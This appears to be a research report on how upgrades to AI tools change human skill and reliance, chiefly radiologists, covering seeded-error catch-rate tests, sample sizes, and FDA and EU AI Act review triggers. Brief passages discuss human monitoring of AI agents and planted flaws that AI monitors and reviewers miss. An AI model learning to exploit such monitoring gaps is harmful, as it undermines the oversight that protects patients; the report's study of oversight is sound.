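In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed, and the European regulator gave similar advice that year. In November 2013, the FAA required airlines to train pilots in specific manual skills by 2019, including recovering from a stall and flying with unreliable speed readings. In 2016, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. A hospital that only encourages its radiologists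 to practise without AI would likewise lack a good way to know how often they do so.

### Whether better tools erode skill faster

Bainbridge's argument implies that people should lose skill faster with a more reliable tool, because they get less practice. No published study seems to have tested this by giving people tools of different accuracy and then measuring how well they work alone. The colonoscopy and coding studies all compared AI with no AI, so they can't show whether upgrading the AI makes people lose more skill.

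The closest test varied how much help the AI gave. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 132 people to put six objects in order using logical clues. In the middle part of the experiment, some could ask an AI for the position of one object, and others for the positions of three. The researchers made the AI always right to avoid the changes in trust that follow mistakes.

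People who had used the more helpful AI did about as well afterwards as people who had never had one. Those who had used the less helpful AI did somewhat worse, though the difference was borderline significant. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. But results for the more helpful AI differed by starting ability. People who had started above average later placed 5.2 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.8 for similar people without AI. Those who had started below average placed 2.6, compared with 3.4, and had also asked for help more often and earlier.

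An upgrade can also make a tool quicker or cheaper to consult. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help in a similar puzzle experiment with 124 people. When help was cheaper, people asked for it about twice as often, though this difference was only weakly significant. They later took longer to solve puzzles alone but placed about as many objects correctly.

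Both experiments lasted about an hour and involved people learning a new puzzle, so they provide little evidence about experts losing skills over years. But they give a hospital reason to monitor its weakest readers after an upgrade, because the average performance of all its readers could stay steady while the weakest fall behind.

### Skills an organisation can let go

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

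The earlier calculation supports him in some cases. If the tool is unavailable at random in less than about 3.6% of cases, the upgrade gives better results overall even if radiologists working alone got every case wrong. Time spent maintaining their unaided skill might then be better spent elsewhere. One comment published by the Science Media Centre about the Polish study sums up this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". But the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before they had it, so that study is a poor example of a tool good enough to make the old skill unnecessary.

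Chehade's example depends on surgeons having gained a better way to handle complications, as well as a better way to operate. His claim also covers only "many" complications, so some patients may still need open surgery. A hospital must have someone who can perform it or a way to transfer those patients in time, but that doesn't mean every surgeon needs the skill. Similarly, a hospital could keep a few radiologists practiced at working without the tool and let the rest rely on it, as long as those few could handle the work if the tool failed.

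A second AI tool could also serve as the backup, but not if it depends on the same network or fails on the same scans. A backup for breakdowns also doesn't replace people's ability to catch mistakes while the tool is running.

### Testing people without the tool

To decide which skills to test, the hospital can list the situations in which it would depend on a person and what that person would have to do in each. The table gives examples for the scan reader.

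| Situation | Skill the hospital depends on | Test without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads a scan | Recognising a bleed | Read past scans whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed |
| The tool breaks down | Reading a full list in time and putting urgent patients first | Work a simulated shift at normal speed |
| The tool can't process the scan | Reading unusual or poor-quality scans | Read a separate set of such scans |
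| Another tool already measures the bleed reliably | None, if that tool has its own backup | No test needed |

Good results with the tool can't replace such a test. In the experiment that varied the price of help, Wu and colleagues predicted how well people would do alone from how well they had done when AI was available. The prediction was too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired, and examines whether contests that ban AI reveal the difference. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI off.

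The hospital should test its radiologists before the upgrade, then again after a few months and after a year, using different scans of similar difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30%, it would need about 290 readings in each round, or 29 from each of ten radiologists, and more if they differ widely in skill. It should also record how long the readings take, because a radiologist who is still accurate but takes twice as long may not get through the list during a breakdown.

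An announced test shows what radiologists can do when they try, but not what they do on an ordinary day. To measure their everyday performance, the hospital can ask them to record their own reading of a few randomly chosen scans before they see the tool's, so patients still benefit from the tool. If radiologists do well in the announced test but badly on these scans, they have probably kept the skill but stopped using it. If they do badly on both, the hospital can compare those who trained before the tool arrived with those who trained after it, to see who needs practice and who needs teaching. Neither test shows whether radiologists would contradict the tool after seeing its answer. The hospital can check that separately by deliberately adding errors to the tool's answers.

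Testers also have to make sure that people work without AI during the test. In an early pilot of the coding experiment, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After Shen and Tamkin warned participants more explicitly, about 25% still did. They eventually switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. A hospital could avoid the problem by running the test on a computer that can't access the tool and having people leave their phones outside the room.

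## Measuring reliance before and after an upgrade

Radiologists who read scans well on their own may still accept an AI tool's mistakes when using it. To find out whether an upgrade has changed this, a hospital has to measure how they handle the old version's output and then the new version's. It has to take the first measurement before the upgrade because it can't do so after switching.

The tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

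### Five measures, from most to least useful

The most useful measure is the catch rate, which is the share of seeded errors that people catch. Seeded errors are outputs that the hospital knows are wrong and places among ordinary ones. Without them, the hospital would have to wait for someone to discover real mistakes, and some are never discovered. The catch rate covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to seed.

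The next measure is wrongful overrides, because people can catch more mistakes just by rejecting more work, good or bad. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose automated checker has failed. If its staff wrongly flag 20% of good work instead of 5%, the share of errors they detect rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no gain in skill. A hospital should therefore also count how often radiologists overturn correct AI readings, using scans whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed.

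Records of the time spent and evidence opened are easy to collect for every case, and they can show that people have stopped checking. If nobody opened the scan for 40% of reports, and the tool is wrong equally often on opened and unopened scans, radiologists can't be catching more than 60% of its mistakes. But the records can't show that the checks people do make are effective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault, so a count of their checks would have been falsely reassuring.

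The override rate, the share of all outputs that people reject, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Surveys of trust are the least useful of the five. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People can misjudge even their own speed. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, cite a study by the non-profit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A survey may still help explain a fall in the catch rate, for example by showing that staff think the new version is much better than it is.

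### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and radiologists still catch 70% of its mistakes. Justified overrides then fall from 7% of cases to 3.5%, although the radiologists are as vigilant as before. A manager who watched only the override rate might conclude that they were checking half as much.

The overall override rate can also hide a real problem. If these radiologists also overturn 2% of correct readings, they override 8.8% of all readings with the old version and 5.4% with the new one. They would override the same 5.4% if they caught only 40% of the new version's mistakes and overturned 3.6% of its correct readings. The team error rate, which was 4.8% before the upgrade, falls to 3.4% in the first case and rises to 6.4% in the second.

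*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates how often people follow an AI from how good their decisions are. In its example, an AI answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets seven right. If a person follows seven of the answers and rejects three, her score depends entirely on which three she rejects.

| Wrong answers she rejects | Right answers she rejects | Final decisions that are right |
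|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 out of 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 out of 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 out of 10 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 out of 10 |

If she couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, she would be right 58% of the time on average, so she would do better to accept every answer.

Even a steady override rate can be a bad sign. When this AI was right 70% of the time, a person who rejected 30% of its answers could have been right every time. If an upgrade makes the AI right 90% of the time and she still rejects 30% of its answers, at least two-thirds of her rejections must be mistakes. She can then be right at most 80% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

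If the hospital knows the override rate and how often the tool and the final reports are right, it can work out both missed mistakes and wrongful overrides for yes-or-no questions, using the calculation applied earlier to Dell'Acqua's recruiters. The calculation requires confirmed diagnoses for a representative sample of scans, and small errors in any of the three figures can distort the result.

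### Telling deference from lack of skill

A fall in the catch rate doesn't reveal its own cause. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, suggest asking people to decide alone, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them decide again. They define two measures, both based on cases where the person and the AI disagree at first:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right

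Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps her right answer / all cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong

A person who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's would score 1 on both. On yes-or-no questions, the two measures are closely related to the miss rate and the wrongful override rate. If a radiologist keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with it, then:

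m = h + (1 − h)(1 − relative self-reliance)

o = k(1 − relative AI reliance)

Here h is the share of scans she misreads when reading alone, among those the tool gets wrong, and k is the same share among those it gets right. Suppose h and k are both 20%, her relative self-reliance is 87.5%, and her relative AI reliance is 90%. She then misses 30% of the tool's mistakes and overturns 2% of its right readings, as in the earlier example.

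If her miss rate rises to 50% after an upgrade, she may be deferring to the tool more, with her relative self-reliance down to 62.5%. Or she may stand by her own readings as firmly as before but misread 43% of the scans the tool gets wrong, because she has lost skill or the tool's remaining mistakes are on harder scans. Encouraging her to trust her own judgement would help only in the first case.

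Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When the AI highlighted the words behind its classification, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant change, while relative self-reliance barely changed. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust survey would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

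This method changes how people work, because they have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include an independent first step. A hospital could use the method on the few randomly chosen scans where radiologists already record their own reading as a skill test, but it shouldn't assume that radiologists treat other scans the same way.

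### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Researchers measuring reliance must also choose how well the tool performs during the test. Morey, Rayo and Woods, of Ohio State University, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rate their concern about ten past intensive-care patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers scored performance as better when ratings were higher for patients who had an emergency and lower for those who didn't.

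Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked in four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both. The AI did well on some cases, moderately on some and badly on others.

Morey and colleagues report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. When predictions were misleading, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Adding explanatory notes made little difference, even when the notes didn't support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the researchers were surprised that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, influenced participants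 so much more than the notes did.

The researchers test people and tools together because separate tests would have been misleading here. The AI's wrong predictions led nurses to misjudge some cases that they found easy on their own. Anyone who had tested the nurses and the AI separately would have expected the nurses to correct those predictions.

They also report good, mediocre and bad AI performance separately, because an average depends on how many bad predictions the test includes. If good predictions improve nurses' performance by 60% and bad ones worsen it by 108%, roughly the middle of the reported ranges, a test with nine good predictions for every bad one would show an average improvement of 43%. That average might justify using the tool, but it would hide how badly nurses did on one patient in ten. With separate results, a hospital can calculate the average for a version that makes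 fewer bad predictions and see whether nurses respond differently to the bad ones that remain.

Time records might not have revealed the problem, since the researchers say it didn't come from a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI. The participants were nearly all students, and they rated their concern rather than making treatment decisions, so the effect on a real ward could be quite different in size. The study also used only one tool, so to learn about an upgrade, a hospital would have to show its staff similar bad predictions before and after they got used to the new version.

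### Running a seeded-error test

Airports have long tested their staff by planting fake threats. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing to insert images of guns and other threats into baggage X-rays and record how screeners responded. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, the share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss.

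The best evidence that such tests reflect how well people catch real errors comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the fake items were also more likely to catch real ones that testers tried to smuggle through. But they caught a larger share of the fake items than of the smuggled ones, so a 90% catch rate on seeded errors doesn't mean that people catch 90% of real mistakes, and a change in the rate is more informative than the rate itself.

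A hospital should start by collecting real mistakes that each version of the AI made on past scans with confirmed diagnoses. It needs two sets of these mistakes. The first contains similar mistakes for both test periods, to show whether radiologists' vigilance has changed. The second contains a representative sample of each version's mistakes, to estimate how often radiologists miss them in practice. If the upgrade removes the mistakes that are easiest to catch, radiologists may do equally well on the first set in both periods but miss a larger share of the second set after the upgrade. No radiologist should see the same scan twice.

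The errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of fake threats from their own airport and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A radiologist might likewise recognise that a colleague had written a wrong reading, so the hospital should use the tool's own wording.

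The next choice is how many errors to seed. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied put fake items into 2.9% of its X-ray images. Seeding makes mistakes more common, and people notice common things more easily. Airports welcome this, but it distorts a measurement. If a new version is wrong on 1% of scans and the hospital seeds errors into another 3%, radiologists meet about four times as many mistakes as they otherwise would. Seeding 1% only doubles the number, but a department that reads 100 scans a day would then need about three months to collect 93 seeded errors, compared with one month at 3%.

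A computer should place the errors at random, and nobody who works alongside the radiologists should know where they are. No seeded error must affect a patient. When an airport screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. A hospital could reveal each seeded error as soon as the radiologist signs or rejects the reading, and hold the report until she has read the scan again. The hold should be automatic, just as no dangerous command could run in Anthropic's test of 1,053 people even if a tester approved it. Where a few minutes' delay could harm a patient, the hospital should instead test radiologists on old scans in a practice session.

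Before the test, staff should know how long it will last and who will see the results, and they should agree to it. The airport's screeners knew the system was monitoring them, but not which bags contained fake items. European rules require airports to retrain screeners who score too low, and some airports also reward or penalise them. A hospital deciding whether to upgrade needs only the group's result. If it punished individuals for missing seeded errors, they might protect themselves by doubting every reading, and would then wrongly override more of them.

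Individual scores would also require far more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake items per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers, if the items were hard enough. They recommend more reliable scores when results have consequences for individuals, and those required several hundred items per screener.

A practice session can also show whether news of an upgrade makes people less careful. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had made it. A hospital could show two groups of radiologists the same wrong readings, telling one group that the old version produced them and the other that the new version did. If the second group caught fewer errors, the new version's reputation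 would be the likely cause. The hospital would have to get the radiologists' consent for a session that might include misleading labels, and explain the labels afterwards.

### How many seeded errors the test needs

The number depends on how large a fall in the catch rate the hospital wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after, and p is their average, then the number needed for each version is about:

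n = (1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, n is about (1.36 + 0.57)²/0.04, or 93. The table gives the figures for other falls from 70%.

| Catch rate after the upgrade | Seeded errors needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 356 |
| 50% | 93 |
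| 40% | 42 |

The hospital needs more answers if its radiologists differ widely in how they respond to the upgrade, because it learns less from several answers by one radiologist than from the same number by different radiologists.

Smaller upgrades need larger tests because a smaller fall in the catch rate is enough to cancel their benefit. In the earlier break-even calculation, an upgrade that cuts the tool's error rate from 10% to 5% breaks even if the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. If the upgrade cuts the error rate only to 8%, it breaks even at a catch rate of 62.5%. The hospital would need 42 seeded errors per version to detect the first fall and about 620 to detect the second.

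Vigilance may have fallen even if a test finds no significant drop. Suppose radiologists catch 65 of 93 seeded errors with the old version and 60 of 93 with the new one. The true change in their catch rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 8. If the seeded errors are representative, a 30-point fall, which would cancel the benefit of halving the tool's error rate, is very unlikely. But the results don't rule out the 7.5-point fall that would cancel the benefit of the smaller upgrade.

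### Slow drift, observation and privacy

A short trial can miss a gradual decline. If the catch rate starts at 70% and falls by two percentage points a month, the hospital would need more than 8,000 seeded errors per version to detect the change after one month. After ten months, the rate would be 50%, and 93 seeded errors per version would be enough. The hospital should repeat the seeded-error test each time it repeats the skill test. The pace of any decline is hard to predict from existing research. Raees and Papangelis found that few studies look at how reliance develops over time, and that 20 of the 22 they reviewed used novices.

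Long-running tests can err in the opposite direction. At the airport, the catch rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the fake items. They recommend replacing more of the easy items when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

People may also check more carefully because they know about the test. If that extra care fades, a hospital that tests the old version first will see checking decline even if the upgrade made no difference. The hospital can reduce this problem by seeding errors for several weeks before it starts counting. If it can run both versions at once, it could instead randomly assign radiologists to them and test both groups over the same months. It can also check whether radiologists started opening more scans when the test began.

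Hospitals can also compare real mistakes from before and after an upgrade. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in AI-generated research and development work, recording whether a person reviewed the output, how serious the defect was and how long it took to discover. A hospital could record the same details whenever a later scan or operation reveals a wrong reading, and might find kinds of mistake that it hadn't thought to seed. It should count these separately from the mistakes that radiologists report while checking, because radiologists who stop checking will report fewer mistakes, which could make the new version look better than it is.

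This monitoring records people's working days in detail, including their pauses and slow shifts. The hospital can replace names with codes that still let it compare each person before and after the upgrade, and delete the detailed logs once it has calculated the results. It should also remove patients' names from the old scans. Codes offer little protection in a small department, where colleagues could easily guess which of three night radiologists missed the most errors, so the hospital should report results only for groups large enough to hide individuals.

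## Choosing what should trigger a fresh safety review

Once a hospital can measure how often its radiologists catch the AI tool's mistakes, it has to decide which results should trigger a new assessment of the tool. Regulators in the United States and Europe have already set triggers for the makers of such tools, but these mostly concern the software and its stated purpose. The regulators give little weight to how people respond to it.

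### Improvements that the FDA authorises in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI tools that read medical images as medical devices. Manufacturers normally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, even if the change is an improvement. They can also write a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. They can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of its 2024 guidance of the same name.

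Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should provide a list of specific changes, a protocol for testing them against standards set beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device and the previous version, and doesn't release a version that fails the tests.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. If the plan covers the change, the manufacturer can release a version that has fewer false alarms and detects instability about as well as before. But if the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan didn't cover prediction. An earlier warning can therefore trigger a review, at least when it turns a detector into a predictor. The example doesn't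 address whether a tool that already predicts instability should need a new review when it starts giving six hours' notice instead of two.

A change in a tool's role can also require a new application. In another example, a manufacturer wants to offer patients a skin-lesion tool designed for doctors. It has to apply again because patient use creates risks the plan didn't address. But the guidance is for manufacturers, so it wouldn't cover a hospital's IT department connecting a scan reader to the booking system.

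Most of the evidence the FDA asks for is about how the software performs on test data. Its sample questions also cover whether these tests are enough or users need to try the device, how the manufacturer might address usability, how it will track misdiagnoses, and whether it could go back to an earlier version. The FDA doesn't ask how often users catch the device's mistakes before and after an update. A manufacturer could measure that in a usability study, but it could follow the guidance without doing so.

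The FDA also expects manufacturers to tell users about changes in performance. This is sensible, but if Collins is right that the wording of an accuracy claim affects how much people check, the announcement itself could raise the miss rate. A usability study should therefore show participants the real announcement along with the new version.

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA between 2023 and 2025 had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the plans included how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only a third used a notice in the software itself. A radiologist might therefore not know that the tool has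 changed.

The FDA doesn't review every update to the other 95% of devices. If a manufacturer decides a change isn't significant enough to need an application, it can document the change and go ahead. A hospital therefore can't assume anyone outside the company has assessed a new version, whether or not the device has a plan.

### How the FDA weighs automation bias

The FDA does discuss automation bias when it explains which software counts as a medical device. US law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement rather than replace it. It must also let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it is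 always a device. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history might be exempt.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, and lawyers disagreed about what had changed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says the agency is "walking back" its use of automation bias and time pressure as factors. National Law Review and Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* point out that the FDA removed most of the language on time pressure from the third criterion but made time pressure a factor under the fourth.

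The text supports the second reading. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29, and the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) shows that the agency still considers the "level of software automation" and the "time-critical nature" of the decision under the fourth criterion. The agency explains that in urgent situations "automation bias increases because there is not sufficient time for the user" to consider other information. Software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the criterion.

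Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's updates incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says they are not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes them as more than minor and calls it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

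The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Automation bias tends to increase when a tool recommends a specific action. An upgrade that replaces a list of possible treatments with one suggestion might therefore lead doctors to check less, yet need no FDA review. The FDA's examples assume that a professional will review, revise and finalise the recommendation, the step most likely to lapse if the suggestions are nearly always right.

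The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to let professionals do. According to Innolitics' transcript, some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets it. However, if doctors could review the reasons for a recommendation but gradually stopped doing so, that alone probably wouldn't make the software a device.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

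The EU AI Act, as amended this year (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial. As in the United States, a manufacturer can therefore get some improvements approved before making them.

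If radiologists stop checking a tool that hasn't changed, that isn't a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the system. An upgrade that leads them to stop checking is a harder case. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements, so a regulator could argue that an unplanned upgrade affects compliance if it makes oversight ineffective. But Article 14 requires providers to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, and it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. A provider could therefore reply that its warnings and training materials still comply.

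Providers must also run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. Those organisations, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to its instructions, and tell the provider about risks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the European Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027. If that template included catch rates as well as accuracy, providers would have a reason to collect catch rates.

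None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. According to National Law Review, the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. High-risk tools already on the market when the duties begin will generally be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. An upgrade to an older scan reader could therefore make it subject to the Act's high-risk duties.

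The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) soften some protections against overreliance. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The regulation also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements for medical devices where device law already gives equivalent protection.

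It also narrows the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps determine whether AI inside a larger product is high-risk. The definition now depends on the provider's intended purpose and excludes AI intended only to assist users or make a service more efficient. A component sold as an aid might therefore stay outside the high-risk rules even if its users let it make decisions that affect safety.

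### Comparing four triggers

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what should prompt a more intensive evaluation of a device in use, and how patterns of use affect its performance over time. It noted that static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The request proposed no policy, so for now a hospital has to choose its own trigger. The table compares four possible triggers.

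| Trigger | Speed | Cost | False alarms | How people could game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new version | Before anyone uses it | A full review for every release | Many, if most upgrades help | The vendor describes a major change as maintenance | New habits and new uses between releases |
| A benchmark change | Within days, before release | Low, once the hospital has a set of past cases | Many, if every gain counts | The vendor trains on the test cases or picks easy ones | How people respond to the tool |
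| A reliance change | About a month after the upgrade | Moderate: seeded errors and staff time | Some, from chance | Managers seed obvious errors | Kinds of mistake that nobody seeded |
| A change in outcomes | Months or years after the upgrade | High, if someone must confirm each diagnosis | Some, from changes in patients or treatment | Staff attribute harm to other causes | Harm that nobody traces to the tool |

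Reviewing every new version is the simplest policy, and it suits tools that change once a year. But if a vendor releases a version every month and each review takes two weeks, the reviewers will spend nearly half the year on one tool. After several uneventful reviews, they may start approving versions as automatically as the radiologists approve readings. Version numbers are also a poor guide to when people's behaviour changes. Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly over several months, with no jump when Anthropic released new models.

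By the earlier arithmetic, the upgrades with the largest benchmark gains are often the safest, so reviewing only those would save effort but could miss riskier upgrades. Slightly less checking can cancel a small gain, but a large enough gain remains a net improvement even if nobody checks. Large gains still deserve attention because they may encourage the hospital to give the tool a new role, but in that case the role change should trigger the review. Benchmark results are more useful for showing that errors have moved to cases that staff seldom check, and for setting the break-even miss rate.

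Outcomes matter most, but they take a long time to reveal a problem. In the earlier example, the tool's error rate halved and the miss rate rose from 30% to 70%, but uncaught mistakes rose only from 3.0% to 3.5% of cases. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the hospital would need about 19,700 cases with confirmed diagnoses from before the upgrade and as many from after it. A department that reads 100 scans a day would need more than six months of scans for each period, even if doctors eventually confirmed every diagnosis. To detect the change in the radiologists' miss rate, it would need only 24 seeded errors per version. If it seeded errors into 3% of scans, it could collect each set in eight days.

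Recalls are a clearer signal, but they reveal problems with the device rather than with how clinicians rely on it. The American Hospital Association article *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, of which 60 were associated with 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so a hospital has good reason to watch a new device closely. The most common causes of recall were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. There may be no recall if a scan reader performs as its manufacturer promised but the radiologist stops catching the mistakes it was always expected to make.

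### The case for measuring reliance, and the objections

A reliance trigger measures the staff's miss rate, which nobody knows before an upgrade. The hospital can estimate the old and new error rates from past cases, but it has to test its staff to learn whether their new miss rate has passed the break-even point. A reliance test also works when habits change without a new version. If staff keep checking well, the hospital can keep a good upgrade without a fresh review.

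Noisy measurements are a serious problem for a small department. One that reads ten scans a day and seeds errors into 3% of them would take about ten months to collect 93 seeded scans. Ten such departments with the same tool could pool their results and finish in a month, though the average might hide one department where nobody checks the tool's output. Noise is a weaker reason to watch outcomes instead, because that would take hundreds of times as much data.

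The hospital might also treat every drop in checking as a fault, even though a better tool justifies some reduction. It can avoid this by setting the limit at the break-even miss rate.

Staff may also object to being watched. Seeded errors partly address this, because the hospital needs only a few dozen responses from the group, not a record of everyone's pauses and clicks. The results may also help staff, for example by showing that they miss more mistakes on shifts where managers allow thirty seconds per scan. But if a hospital has only three night radiologists, no way of reporting the results will keep them anonymous. That hospital should combine their results with another site's or rely on voluntary practice sessions, and accept that it will know less about night-time checking.

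Reviews can delay upgrades that would help patients. In the department with 100 scans a day, an upgrade that halves the tool's error rate prevents 1.5 uncaught mistakes a day if people check as well as before. A two-month delay for review would then let through about 90 mistakes that the upgrade would have prevented. The hospital can usually avoid this delay by measuring reliance while people use the new version. If everyone stopped checking, the upgrade would add two uncaught mistakes a day. If those are the only two possibilities, releasing it at once means fewer uncaught mistakes on average unless the chance that everyone stops checking is above 43%. The hospital can reduce the risk further by giving the new version to half of its radiologists first. Where one mistake could kill many people, it should test the new version in simulation before anyone relies on it.

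The hardest objection to answer is that nobody is clearly responsible for deciding when a new review is needed. The vendor knows when the software changes, but only the hospital can see whether radiologists open the scans, and it may not know about the change. Neither has much reason to look for problems, since the vendor sells the tool on its accuracy and the hospital may have bought it to save time. The FDA's guidance on change plans is for manufacturers. The AI Act gives monitoring duties to providers and oversight duties to deployers, but doesn't expressly require either to measure how many mistakes people catch.

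A contract can fill much of this gap. The vendor could promise to announce every change, keep the old version available for comparison, and supply examples of both versions' mistakes. The hospital would run the seeded tests, share the results, and name someone who can order a review. It would also be responsible for any new role it gives the tool. In Europe, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital should get legal advice before it adapts a scan reader to discharge patients automatically.

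### A rule that combines the triggers

The four triggers work better together. Suppose the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and radiologists missed 30% of the old version's mistakes, so the benefit disappears if they miss 60% of the new version's. The hospital could order a review if any of these happens:

- The upper confidence limit of the new miss rate is above 60%.
- The tool's role changes.
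- A scheduled test shows that the miss rate has drifted past the same limit, even if there is no new version.

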